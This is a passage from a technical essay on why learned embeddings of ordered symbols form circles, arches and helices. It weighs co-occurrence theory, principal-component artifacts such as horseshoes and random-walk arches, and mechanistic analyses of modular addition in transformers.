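where δ is an infinitely narrow spike. This turns the search for eigenvectors into the differential equation of a vibrating string, whose solutions are sines and cosines. The conditions at the two ends then fix the frequencies. The sine waves must satisfy tan k = −σk, and the cosine waves, after centring, tan k = k/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k²).

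For σ = 1, the first component is proportional to sin(2.03x) and accounts for 45% of the variance. It rises through most of the period and so puts the years in order. The second is proportional to cos(3.29x) and accounts for 20%. It is high in the middle of the period and low near both ends. Plotted against each other, the two form an open arch. The later components are faster waves with less variance. They are the ripples other researchers had noticed along such curves.

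The order along the first component isn't perfect, even in this idealised case. The wave sin(2.03x) peaks at x = 0.77 and then falls. If the range were 1700 to 2020, the years after about 1984 would fold back slightly. Some folding occurs at any finite width because k is always greater than π/2.

The waves also explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) could use a linear probe (a weighted sum of a vector's components) to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of events from a language model's internal vectors. A weighted sum of sine waves can approximate a straight ramp, and each added frequency improves the fit. On a cycle with many symbols, one frequency leaves 39% of the variance in position unexplained, and ten leave about 6%. A probe can therefore recover a date from a curved layout in which no single axis is a timeline.

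### Fits to Wikipedia and to a language model

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000. The entries for pairs of months and pairs of years depended mainly on the interval between the two. The researchers estimated σ from these counts and compared the predicted curves with the embeddings. The months formed a circle and the years an open arch. Pairs of later components traced the looping curves produced by plotting one sine wave against another. When the researchers treated each calendar date, such as "January 1", as one symbol, the 365 dates followed the same kind of curves.

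They found similar shapes in the language model Gemma 2 2B, using prompts such as "In the year 1776". For Gemma, the evidence is mainly that the plots look alike.

The exceptions mostly have plain explanations. "May" lies off the circle because it is also a verb. Karkada and colleagues leave it out when they compute the axes. In Gemma, a prompt that makes clear "May" is a month largely removes the distortion. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which a great many Wikipedia articles cover. Gemma processes years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar vectors, which the theory doesn't predict. With the 48 contiguous US states, Gemma's first component mostly separated two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest. Karkada and colleagues dropped this component before comparing the others with a map.

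The theory also gets the overall size of the curves wrong, though the relative sizes of the waves still match its predictions. The derivation assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but in Wikipedia about half of them are negative.

The proofs don't cover transformers, so they don't explain the resemblance in Gemma. One suggestion is that language models learn the statistics of word pairs early in training and build on them. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) offers another explanation, based on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions in a text. Attention's average effect over a whole corpus correlates strongly with co-occurrence, so this effect could carry the pair statistics into the model's internal vectors.

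### Removing the sentences that name two months

The months still formed a circle in the right order after Karkada and colleagues erased the data on how often months co-occur with each other, as in "open from April to October". They describe the test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but they edited the matrix directly. They set every month-by-month entry of M to 0, the value for independent words, and left the rest unchanged. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, and the inner products of the month vectors closely matched the erased entries.

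The circle survives because many other words vary with the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose each seasonal word i has a time of year t_i at which it is most common, so that its frequency at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − t_i)]

where g is a bump centred on zero that averages to zero over the year. If words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

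P_ij = P_i P_j [1 + K(t_i − t_j)]

where K is the average over the year of one bump multiplied by a shifted copy of itself. Translation symmetry was an assumption before, and here it follows from the hidden variable t. It also holds for all the seasonal words, not only for the months.

The eigenvalues of the leading seasonal waves grow in proportion to N, the number of seasonal words. Erasing the 12-by-12 block of entries for the months changes 144 numbers, however large N is. If N is large, this change is too small to disturb the leading eigenvectors, and the months keep their positions because of seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach".

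The result depends on having far fewer dimensions than words. In the idealised theory, an embedding with 25,000 dimensions would reproduce the erased entries as zeros, and the circle would disappear. With 1,000 dimensions, the embedding can keep only the broad patterns in M, and season is one of them.

In a smaller version, Karkada and colleagues used a matrix of only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words. The seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. However, they had chosen the seasonal words with a score that uses the months' vectors and their known positions in the year, so the selection already depended on the order of the months. Randomly chosen words are a better control, and they also reduced the error as more were added, though more slowly.

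On this view, analogies also follow from the statistics of the data. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) describes words by discrete attributes, such as male or female, that each affect the surrounding words independently. In that model, vector arithmetic completes analogies ("king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen"), even when one removes the co-occurrences of the word pairs that make up the analogy.

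### Other symmetries: chords and stars

Renaming each month as the one after it leaves the statistics nearly unchanged. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other sets of renamings. Each set must form a group, meaning that combining any two of its renamings, or undoing one, gives a renaming that is also in the set.

If M stays the same under every transformation in the group, and the group can map any symbol to any other, the possible coordinates of the embeddings are entries of the group's irreducible representations. These are the smallest systems of matrices that multiply the way the transformations combine. For shifts around a cycle, the entries are sine and cosine waves. The data determine only how much variance each representation gets.

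Storan and colleagues compared predicted and actual vectors in several cases. The scores below are average cosine similarities for the leading circles or the sphere, after the rotation that best aligns the two sets of vectors.

| Symbols | Source of the vectors | Predicted layout | Cosine | Cosine with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 17 million words of Wikipedia | Circles | 0.96 | 0.35 |
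| 24 major and minor chords | 371 Bach chorales | Two interleaved circles | 0.98 | not given |
| 39 stars and constellations | Four star guides | Sphere | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| 188 stars and constellations | The language model Mistral Large 2 | Sphere | 0.92 | 0.12 |

For the chords, the transformations are transposition, which moves every chord by the same number of semitones, and inversion, which swaps major and minor chords. A matrix with exactly this symmetry has 19 free numbers instead of 300, yet it accounts for 82% of the variation in the chord statistics. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords accounted for nearly as much.

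In the leading plane, moving up one semitone turns a chord by 150°. Moving up seven semitones, or a fifth, turns it by 1,050°, which is 30° short of three full turns. Neighbours on the circle are therefore a fifth apart, as in the circle of fifths from music theory. As with Paccanaro and Hinton's ten numbers, the order round the circle isn't the counting order. But here the data do favour the order by fifths, because chords a fifth apart often go together in tonal music.

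Berdnikov and Liokumovich reported in 2026 that language models, when asked about positions in the sky, arrange stars and constellations on a sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the components should be spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere. The three harmonics of degree 1 are the coordinates of a point on the sphere, and the five of degree 2 have a finer pattern. Storan and colleagues predicted that the models' vectors would contain the higher degrees as well as degree 1, and they found the degrees in the expected order in five of the seven models.

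The evidence that the model's sphere comes from text is weaker. The researchers chose four star guides from 24 astronomy books because co-occurrence in those four correlated with the stars' true positions, which favours the result they were looking for. The Wikipedia sample, about 130 times as large, showed no such correlation. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much star-guide text would produce a sphere as clear as the model's. A large language model could well have been trained on that much, but nobody has measured the statistics of its training data.

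Other concepts have no such symmetry. Animals, for example, divide into mammals and birds, which divide further. Nava and Wyart's *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the account to such hierarchies by linking the eigenvalues of the co-occurrence matrix to a progression from coarse distinctions to fine ones.

### Is it only word association?

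If word-pair counts alone can produce a map, the map seems to be poor evidence that a language model has learned geography. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tests whether they can, using Gurnee and Tegmark's data on 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. He replaces the language model's internal vectors with ordinary word vectors, averaged over the words in each name.

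These averages accounted for 50–59% of the variance in the places' coordinates and 42–57% of the variance in year of death. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on Llama-2 models had reached 88–91% and 79–84%, respectively. Much of the gap came from ambiguous names. When Barenholtz used fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish people and places that share a name, the figures rose to 79% and 80%. On the same items, Llama-2-7B reached about 90% and 82%. He concludes that successful decoding alone isn't enough to distinguish a model of the world from word associations, but he doesn't claim that language models lack a model of the world.

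If a hidden variable drives the statistics, embeddings that track the statistics also track that variable, which is a good reason to doubt the stronger conclusion that these layouts are "only" statistics. In the seasonal model, the matrix entry for two words depends only on their times of year, and the leading eigenvectors are waves in that time. An embedding that captures this pattern has captured the correct order of the months, even though it did so through word counts.

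This reply depends on correctly identifying the hidden variable. It is convincing for the months, since the seasons affect which words people use. For places, Barenholtz's results suggest that the variable is mostly the country. Predicting each place's position from its country's average alone accounts for about 96% of the variance. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.06 for one set of averaged word vectors and 0.35 for Llama-2-7B. When he left a continent out of the probe's training data, the probe did worse on that continent than a constant guess would have, for every set of vectors.

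So the word vectors encode roughly which places belong together, and a probe can turn this into an imprecise map, given the coordinates of enough places. Predictions from Llama-2 were more precise, with half falling within about 760 km of the true location, compared with 2,450 km for the vectors of Wikipedia articles. Barenholtz leaves open whether the extra precision comes from richer word associations or from something of a different kind.

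### Where pair counts contain no order

The theory applies only to data whose structure shows up in pairs of symbols, so it doesn't help with tasks whose targets depend on combinations of symbols. Suppose a network learns to add the numbers 0 to 9 modulo 10 from the complete table of 100 sums. Every first number occurs exactly once with every second number, and therefore exactly once with every answer. Since no pairing is more common than another, every entry of the co-occurrence matrix between these positions is zero, and the theory predicts no layout. Yet networks trained on modular addition do develop circles. The order in this data is in triples, such as 3 and 4 with their sum, 7.

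In ordinary addition, by contrast, larger numbers occur with larger answers, so the distribution of answers contains some information about the order of the numbers. This would explain why PCA on the raw triplets did so much better there in Paccanaro and Hinton's experiments. The nuclear helix also can't be derived from pair counts, because a table of which proton numbers occur with which neutron numbers contains no binding energies.

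Even when the data consist of pairs, pair counts may not be enough to explain the geometry. Networks that memorise the edges of a graph also develop layouts that follow its leading eigenvectors, but it is less clear in this case why training should favour them.

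## The view that principal components can create the pattern

The calculation that puts the months on a circle uses only the fact that the similarity of two months depends on the gap between them. The same calculation works for minutes in a recording or villages along a road. Some researchers doubt that arches, waves and ripples in a projection are evidence of anything particular, because principal component analysis produces them from almost any data that change gradually.

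In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, Shinn (2023) traces such waves to smoothness and shifts, two common properties of data that can be present when nothing in the data oscillates.

### Waves from smoothness and from shifts

Suppose 100 positions in a row each have a vector, and neighbouring positions have similar vectors. A coordinate that jumps up and down between neighbours can't have much variance, so the first principal component changes slowly, typically rising from one end of the row to the other. The second must also change slowly but be uncorrelated with the first, and a curve that is high in the middle and low at both ends meets both conditions. Each later component has one more bend and less variance than the one before.

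If the covariance depends only on the gap between positions, these curves are sine and cosine waves, by the same calculation as for the months. In *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, Park (2024) finds the same link between components and Fourier modes for physical systems on grids of any dimension. The components are still waves when the positions form an open row and the covariance falls exponentially with the gap, as Karkada and colleagues showed for historical years.

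Shifts have a similar effect. Konstantin (2012) built a vector from 50 random levels, each held for five positions, and made 1,000 copies, shifting each by a random amount. The principal components are sine and cosine waves, although the original vector was random, because averaging over all shifts makes the covariance between two positions depend only on the gap between them, whatever the vector looks like. An embedding table would have this property if each column contained the same bump over a different stretch of the numbers.

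PCA uses only the covariance, so it can't distinguish between datasets with the same covariance. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's paper, illustrates this with an ordinary cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur, which all have the same principal components.

The best-known case comes from genetics. In the 1970s, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and his colleagues began mapping the principal components of gene frequencies and interpreted the gradients as traces of ancient migrations, such as the spread of farming into Europe. Novembre and Stephens (2008), in *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, simulated populations that exchanged migrants only with their neighbours, at a constant rate, with no large-scale migration. Principal component maps of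 the simulated data had similar gradients and saddles. These maps reflected geography, because neighbouring populations got similar values, but a gradient alone was not evidence of a particular migration.

### The principal components of a random walk

A random walk starts at the origin and adds an independent random step each time, so it has no target and no built-in periodic pattern. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives the walk's principal components for a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps.

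In such a space, independent steps are nearly perpendicular. If each step has length one, the inner product of the positions at times s and t is the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t. Multiplying by the inverse of this table of inner products amounts, except at the ends, to doubling each entry and subtracting its two neighbours. For a wave over a walk of n steps, this gives

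2 cos(πkt/n) − cos(πk(t − 1)/n) − cos(πk(t + 1)/n) = 2[1 − cos(πk/n)] cos(πkt/n)

The wave is therefore an eigenvector. Its eigenvalue in the original table is one over the factor in front,

λ_k = 1 / (2[1 − cos(πk/n)]) ≈ n²/(π²k²)

where the approximation holds for k much smaller than n. Variance falls as 1/k², and since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, component k has a share of 6/(π²k²). The first four components hold 61%, 15%, 7% and 4% of the variance, and the first twelve hold about 95%.

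The coordinates scale with the square root of the variance. Writing θ for πt/n, the first two are proportional to cos θ and ½ cos 2θ. Because cos 2θ = 2 cos² θ − 1, plotting y = ½ cos 2θ against x = cos θ gives

y = x² − ½

which is a parabola. The walk seems to cross steadily from one side of the plot to the other, turning once on the way. The first coordinate changes in the same direction at every step, so its rank correlation with time is perfect. A researcher who knew only the plot might report one process that develops steadily and another that reverses halfway.

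A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely. In the blog post *the purposeful drunkard*, a walk in five dimensions still looks random after projection, while one in 500 dimensions follows a clean arch. While working with Nina Panickssery on networks that learn modular addition, the post's author had plotted the path of a program that sampled the network's weights. The smooth curves misled them into concluding that the sampler was drifting in some hidden direction, although all their other measurements suggested that it was stable.

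Neural network training has the same problem, because each set of weights is a small change to the one before. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the variances along the training path of ResNet-50, an image classifier, resembled those of a random walk with drift. An arch in a PCA plot of training can still mark a real event. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports training paths that turn around on the second component. The paper treats the turn as meaningful only because it coincides with the lowest error on a different distribution of tasks, an error measured without PCA.

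### Horseshoes and hidden orders

Statisticians had seen the arch long before, in archaeology, ecology and psychology, and called it a horseshoe. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) explains why the arch appears in multidimensional scaling, which takes a table of distances and finds points that fit them. With ordinary straight-line distances, this method gives the same picture as PCA.

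If points lie evenly along a line and the table contains their exact distances, scaling recovers the line. Diaconis and colleagues consider the case where only the short distances are accurate. They replace each distance d with 1 − exp(−d), which is close to d for near neighbours but levels off for distant pairs. The leading components then become a sine and a cosine wave, and plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe. EMBL's *Horseshoes in multi-dimensional scaling* (2024) demonstrates this with 41 points on a straight line in 24 dimensions. Scaling reproduces the line from the true distances, but capping the long distances bends it into a horseshoe, and a lower cap bends it further.

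The random walk belongs to the same family. The pattern depends on how fast the squared distance between two points grows with the gap between their positions in the order.

| Squared distance | First component | Second component | Plot of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to gap² | 100% | 0% | Straight line |
| Proportional to gap | 61% | 15% | Parabola |
| 1 − exp(−gap), for a row of length 1 | 52% | 18% | Horseshoe |
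| Equal for all pairs | No larger than the others | No larger than the others | No order |

According to *A Horseshoe for Multidimensional Scaling*, horseshoes also arise when the matrix entries depend only on the gap but aren't exponential, provided the matrix is totally positive, meaning that no square matrix formed from a selection of its rows and columns has a negative determinant. Each successive eigenvector of such a matrix typically crosses zero once more than the one before, which gives the same progression from a slope to an arch to faster ripples.

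Diaconis and colleagues tested their explanation on votes in the US House of Representatives in 2005. They took the 401 members who had voted on at least 90% of the roll calls and defined the distance between two members as roughly the share of 669 votes on which they disagreed. The plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party. The horseshoe shape does not correspond to anything in American politics, but the order of the members along the curves agreed fairly well with two outside organisations' ratings of how liberal they were, based on selected votes.

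The exceptions arise because the computed order reflects how often members voted alike, which is related to ideology but not the same thing. For example, Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, both Republicans, had the same 15% rating from one of the organisations but ranked 248th and 373rd in the computed order. Each had taken the liberal side on three of the 20 votes used for the rating, but never on the same vote.

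One has to read the order along the curve, because the first component alone folds back at the ends, as it does for the historical years. It folds back more when similarity fades quickly. For the numbers 0 to 99, with a similarity that fades exponentially over about ten numbers, Karkada and colleagues' formulas give the first component only 19% of the variance, and roughly the outer fifth at each end runs backwards along it. The order is still intact on the arch formed by the first two components.

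### Why the order of arbitrary symbols is different

Consecutive positions in a random walk are close together because each one is the previous one plus a small step. By contrast, the rows of an embedding table start out independent, so the table is smooth in numerical order only if training moved the embeddings of neighbouring numbers close together.

PCA can't create this order, because it doesn't use the names of the symbols. If training had produced an equally smooth path through the numbers in a random order, such as 41, 6, 93, 17, PCA would give the same arch with the labels in that order. The sceptics are right that the bend, the ripples and the falling variances need no special explanation once the embedding table is smooth. But they haven't explained why it is smooth along 0, 1, 2, 3, an order that none of the inputs specified. An ordered arch is therefore much better evidence of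 learned order in a table of symbols than in a time series.

The curve is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because accurate similarities between near neighbours are enough to lay out the whole row, as the horseshoes show. In the example with the numbers 0 to 99, the squared distance from 5 to 50 is 98.9% of its maximum, and the squared distance from 5 to 90 is 99.98%. These are practically equal, yet 5, 50 and 90 are well separated along the plotted curve. Testing whether a table encodes how far apart distant numbers are requires comparing distances in the full space.

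A closed circle is harder to dismiss as an artifact of principal components than an arch. The ends of an arch stay well apart, so a circle of months shows that the similarities continue from December to January, even though their smoothness explains why the circle is neat.

In networks trained on modular addition, the first components are not the slowest waves, as they should be if the pattern came from smoothness in counting order. In the network that *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) analyses, the first two components complete 35 cycles over the full set of numbers, the next two complete 8, and the two after that complete 25. Plotting two components with the same frequency gives a circle, but plotting the first against the third gives a looping curve, because that projection mixes two circles. Earlier researchers had found such non-circular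 plots puzzling.

The wave shape is still unsurprising here. Modular addition treats all numbers alike, and a Gram matrix that depends only on the gap between two numbers has waves as eigenvectors even if neighbouring numbers aren't similar. The large share of the variance in a few particular frequencies does need an explanation.

### The reply from nuclear physics

Kitouni and colleagues, whose network arranged proton and neutron numbers on a helix, devote a section of their paper to this objection. They argue first that the network's performance depends on the leading components. They projected the embeddings onto the first k components, set the rest to zero, transformed the result back and passed it through the remaining layers. They did the same at the hidden layers. A relatively small number of components restored most of the accuracy on binding energy. They reason that if these components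 were meaningless, removing the others should have reduced accuracy much more.

This shows that the leading components contain information the network needs, but the sceptics can accept that. In any smooth table, the first few components hold most of the variance. Keeping only those components moves each symbol a little and leaves neighbours close together, so the network's predictions should stay accurate whether or not the waves have any meaning.

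The test also gives no information about individual components. Keeping the first five gives the same result as keeping any five perpendicular axes that span the same space, and the curves along those other axes could look completely different. Kitouni and colleagues add that the behaviour seems fairly universal, and mention language models that researchers have compressed in this way. If nearly every network behaves like this, the result is weak evidence that the nuclear embeddings are special.

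Their second argument is that the patterns don't look like phantom oscillations, in which each component has its own frequency and slower waves carry more variance. This is convincing for the split between even and odd numbers. A coordinate that alternates between even and odd is the fastest possible wave, so it should have the least variance if the pattern comes from smoothness. In a random walk of 118 steps, one for each proton number, it would have about 5,600 times less variance than the first component. But in the nuclear network, even and odd proton numbers separate along the third component, which the pairing of protons and neutrons can explain and smoothness can't.

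The same argument works less well for the helix. In a random walk, the first component runs steadily in one direction while the second and third trace a loop around it, so a single turn could be an artifact. Several turns of equal width would need two components with the same frequency and a third that increases steadily, and similarity that simply fades with distance doesn't produce them. Two observations that don't depend on the shape of the waves are better evidence against an artifact: the helix appeared only when binding energy was a target, and reshaping it changed the predictions systematically.

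### What to compare the picture with

An untrained table of the same size is the simplest comparison. Its principal components have unequal variances, even though no direction in it is special. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein point out that PCA sorts components by variance, so chance differences always produce a downward slope. For 100 symbols with 256 random coordinates each, random matrix theory puts the first component at about 2.6% of the variance and the last at about 0.1%. A trained table's first component should explain clearly more variance than the untrained table's before anyone interprets it. But an untrained table isn't smooth, so it has no arches or ripples, and passing this test doesn't rule out phantom waves.

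One can test the order by shuffling the names among the trained vectors. This changes only which name goes with which position, so the shape of the cloud and all the variances stay the same. Repeating the shuffle a few thousand times shows how strong a rank correlation chance alone produces. With 100 symbols, typical values are around 0.1 in either direction, and with short lists such as digits or months they are much larger. A researcher who looked through ten components and reported the best one has to do the same for every shuffle.

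Training a second network with the targets shuffled among the examples can test whether the order came from the relation between inputs and answers, which shuffling the names can't do. The second network has to memorise answers unrelated to the inputs, but the symbols, their frequencies, the optimiser and the weight decay stay the same. Any order in its embeddings must therefore come from one of these rather than from that relation. The shuffling has to destroy the relation, and consistently renaming the numbers would not, because it leaves the task unchanged.

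A comment below *the purposeful drunkard* proposes shuffling the data to break their correlations and checking whether the real variances exceed the shuffled ones. This is a reasonable test for whether there is any structure, but it wouldn't have helped the post's author, because a random walk has 61% of its variance along one component and passes easily.

For claims about shape, a better comparison is an artificial table that is as smooth as the trained one but has no other structure. One can measure how similarity falls as the gap between symbols grows, fit a smoothly declining curve, build a Gram matrix from that curve and compute its principal components. Smoothness is enough to explain any arches and ripples that also appear in the artificial table. The artificial table would not reproduce the even-odd split in the nuclear embeddings or the extra similarity that d'Ascoli and colleagues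 found between integers that differ by a multiple of 6.

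## The view that only what the network computes counts

All these comparisons examine the embedding table alone. A pattern could pass every one of them and still have no effect on the network's answers, since the later layers may depend on other directions of the vectors. Some researchers therefore accept a projection as evidence only with an account of how the network combines the vectors and how removing the pattern changes its answers.

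They have worked this out in most detail for addition modulo a prime p. The network receives two of the symbols 0 to p − 1 and has to choose the symbol for their sum. Both the inputs and the answers are arbitrary symbols.

### A circle that appeared with generalisation

Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on this task with p = 53. It soon answered all the training sums correctly but began to get unseen sums right only much later. Power and colleagues reported this kind of delay in 2022 and named it grokking. While the network had only memorised its training sums, neither PCA nor t-SNE showed any structure in the embeddings. When it reached perfect accuracy on unseen sums, the embeddings formed a circle in the first two principal components.

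Liu and colleagues explain this with their toy model, in which pairs of numbers with the same answer end up with the same sum of embeddings. A network that has learned the answer for one such pair therefore also has the answer for the others. But a transformer doesn't have to add its embeddings, so the toy model doesn't show what the transformer does with its circle. Liu and colleagues also warn that a projection can miss structure, which makes it hard to prove that generalisation never happens without that structure.

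### The calculation behind the circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, traced the calculation through a one-layer transformer trained with p = 113 on 30% of the 12,769 pairs. The network first memorised the training pairs, then generalised after about 10,000 passes through the data.

They measured how much of each Fourier mode the embedding table contained, rather than relying on a plot of principal components, and found that 6 of the 56 possible frequencies stood out. The rest of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency k, each step from one number to the next turns the wave by an angle w = 2πk/113.

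For each frequency, the table supplies the cosine and sine of wa and wb, which are the positions of the two numbers on a circle. The attention and hidden layers then combine them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

These are the coordinates of the sum on the same circle. Counting past 112 takes care of itself, because adding 113 turns the angle by k full turns. The output layer gives each possible answer c the score

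cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. Some wrong answer always lies next to the right one on the circle, and it scores cos(2π/113), or 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network adds the scores from all five frequencies, and a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. If the frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores only 2.59.

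A weighted sum of these five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues then tested the account by ablation, removing part of the network's internal values and measuring the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. In the hidden layer, keeping only the ten directions that carry the five cosines and sines halved the loss. Deleting those ten directions raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess.

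The small number of frequencies is the important finding, because any network that adds correctly has scores that depend on a + b − c, and one can always write such scores as a sum of waves. A lookup table that gives 1 to the right answer and 0 to all others would contain all 56 frequencies in equal amounts, so removing five of them would hardly matter.

Nanda and colleagues used this difference to track training. Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorised, and the five frequencies contributed nothing. From then until about pass 9,400, removing them increasingly harmed its answers on the training sums, so the network was already building the calculation, although accuracy on unseen sums had not yet improved. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen sums jumped. The embedding table also became much more concentrated on a few frequencies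 then. A clean circle therefore appears rather late, thousands of passes after the calculation starts to form. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, their networks did not generalise.

### Two algorithms that start from the same circle

These ablations changed the hidden layer and the outputs, so they leave some doubt about how the network gets from the two positions on the circle to the position of the sum. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that there is more than one way. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer with p = 59, an ordinary one and one with its attention fixed to give both numbers the same weight. Both reached perfect accuracy and had circles in their principal components.

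Zhong and colleagues use the name Clock for the calculation that Nanda and colleagues described, because it adds angles as one does when reading a clock. The Clock calculation has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by a quantity that depends on b. Attention can do this, since it multiplies vectors by weights that depend on the input. With fixed attention, the network can only average the two embeddings before passing them to the hidden layer.

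The alternative calculation, which they named Pizza, starts from this average. The midpoint between the two numbers on the circle is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

The midpoint of a pair's two embeddings lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at the angle w(a + b)/2. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line. If one pair's sum is p more than another's, their angles differ by a whole number of half turns, which can put their midpoints on the same side of the centre or on opposite sides. The network must therefore identify the line regardless of which side the midpoint is on.

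Doubling the angle does this, and absolute values are enough to double it approximately, because

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

with an error of at most 0.17. Taking the absolute values of the midpoint's two coordinates and subtracting them gives roughly |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b)). A similar combination along diagonal axes gives the sine. The score for answer c is then

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

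This is Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are.

Both 3 + 3 and 1 + 5 make 6. With p = 7 and w = 2π/7, Clock gives the answer 6 a score of 1 for either sum, and the best wrong answers, 5 and 0, score 0.62. In Pizza, the midpoint of 3 and 3 is the point for 3, so the factor is 1 and the scores are the same as Clock's. But the points for 1 and 5 are almost opposite each other on the circle, and their midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre. The right answer therefore scores 0.22 and the best wrong answers score 0.14. This reduces the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 0.08, which a little noise could reverse.

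#### How the hidden layer doubles the angle

The hidden units in these networks are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Two of them make an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Trained networks spread the work over many more units than that. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found that each unit responds to midpoints in one direction φ and raises the scores of answers at the doubled angle 2φ. With very many units, one for every direction, their contributions add up to an integral over a full turn,

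∫ ReLU(cos(s − φ)) cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − wc)

where s = w(a + b)/2, so the result is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). The hidden layer approximates this integral the way students approximate the area under a curve, with each unit contributing one rectangle. Yip and colleagues confirmed the pattern in another 150 networks.

#### Help from a second circle

Pizza's weakness is pairs on opposite sides of the circle. A second circle with twice the frequency can compensate, because opposite points on the original circle nearly coincide there. Zhong and colleagues found such extra circles in the embedding table. The extra circle contributes a score of

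−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

which is largest for exactly the pairs that the original circle handles badly. For p = 7, the last column of this table adds the extra circle at 0.42 times full strength.

| Sum | Clock's score for 6 | Pizza's score for 6 | Pizza with the extra circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 0 + 6 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 2 + 4 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 1 + 5 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.60 |

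With this addition, the score for the right answer hardly depends on the pair, as in Clock. Yip and colleagues had noticed that the outputs of supposed Pizza networks look more like Clock's than the Pizza formula predicts, and attribute this to doubled frequencies.

### Measurements that tell the algorithms apart

Small changes to the embeddings have different effects in the two algorithms. In Pizza, only the sum of the two embeddings matters, so nudging a's vector has the same effect on a score as nudging b's vector in the same direction. Zhong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of a score with respect to the two embeddings, averaged over many examples. The similarity should be 100% for Pizza. For Clock, differentiating the formula gives a similarity of cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs. The measured similarity was 99.37% for the network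 with fixed attention and 33.36% for the ordinary transformer. By this measure, the ordinary transformer is clearly not a Pizza, but it isn't a pure Clock either.

They also measured how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, compared with its variation over all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference determines the score, as in Pizza, and a value near 1 means the difference has no influence. The value was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary transformer.

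In the most direct test, Zhong and colleagues changed the embedding table itself, keeping two principal components that form one circle and deleting the others. The network with fixed attention still answered 32.8% of all sums correctly, but its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, while the ordinary transformer's accuracy did not depend on a − b. In the fixed-attention network, Pizza's formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, and Clock's for about 75%. The two formulas are so similar that Clock's would account for about 80% even in a perfect Pizza network.

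Zhong and colleagues then mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks switched from Pizza to Clock fairly abruptly as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks switched at a higher share. This comparison covers only the 34% of perfectly accurate one-layer transformers whose first four principal components were almost pure waves. Many of the rest probably use circles too, since components of different frequencies don't look circular when plotted against each other.

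### Is there one algorithm after all?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) reply that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare it with the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a sum modulo 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows the sum to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on, so the sum must be 10, the only number below 91 on both lists.

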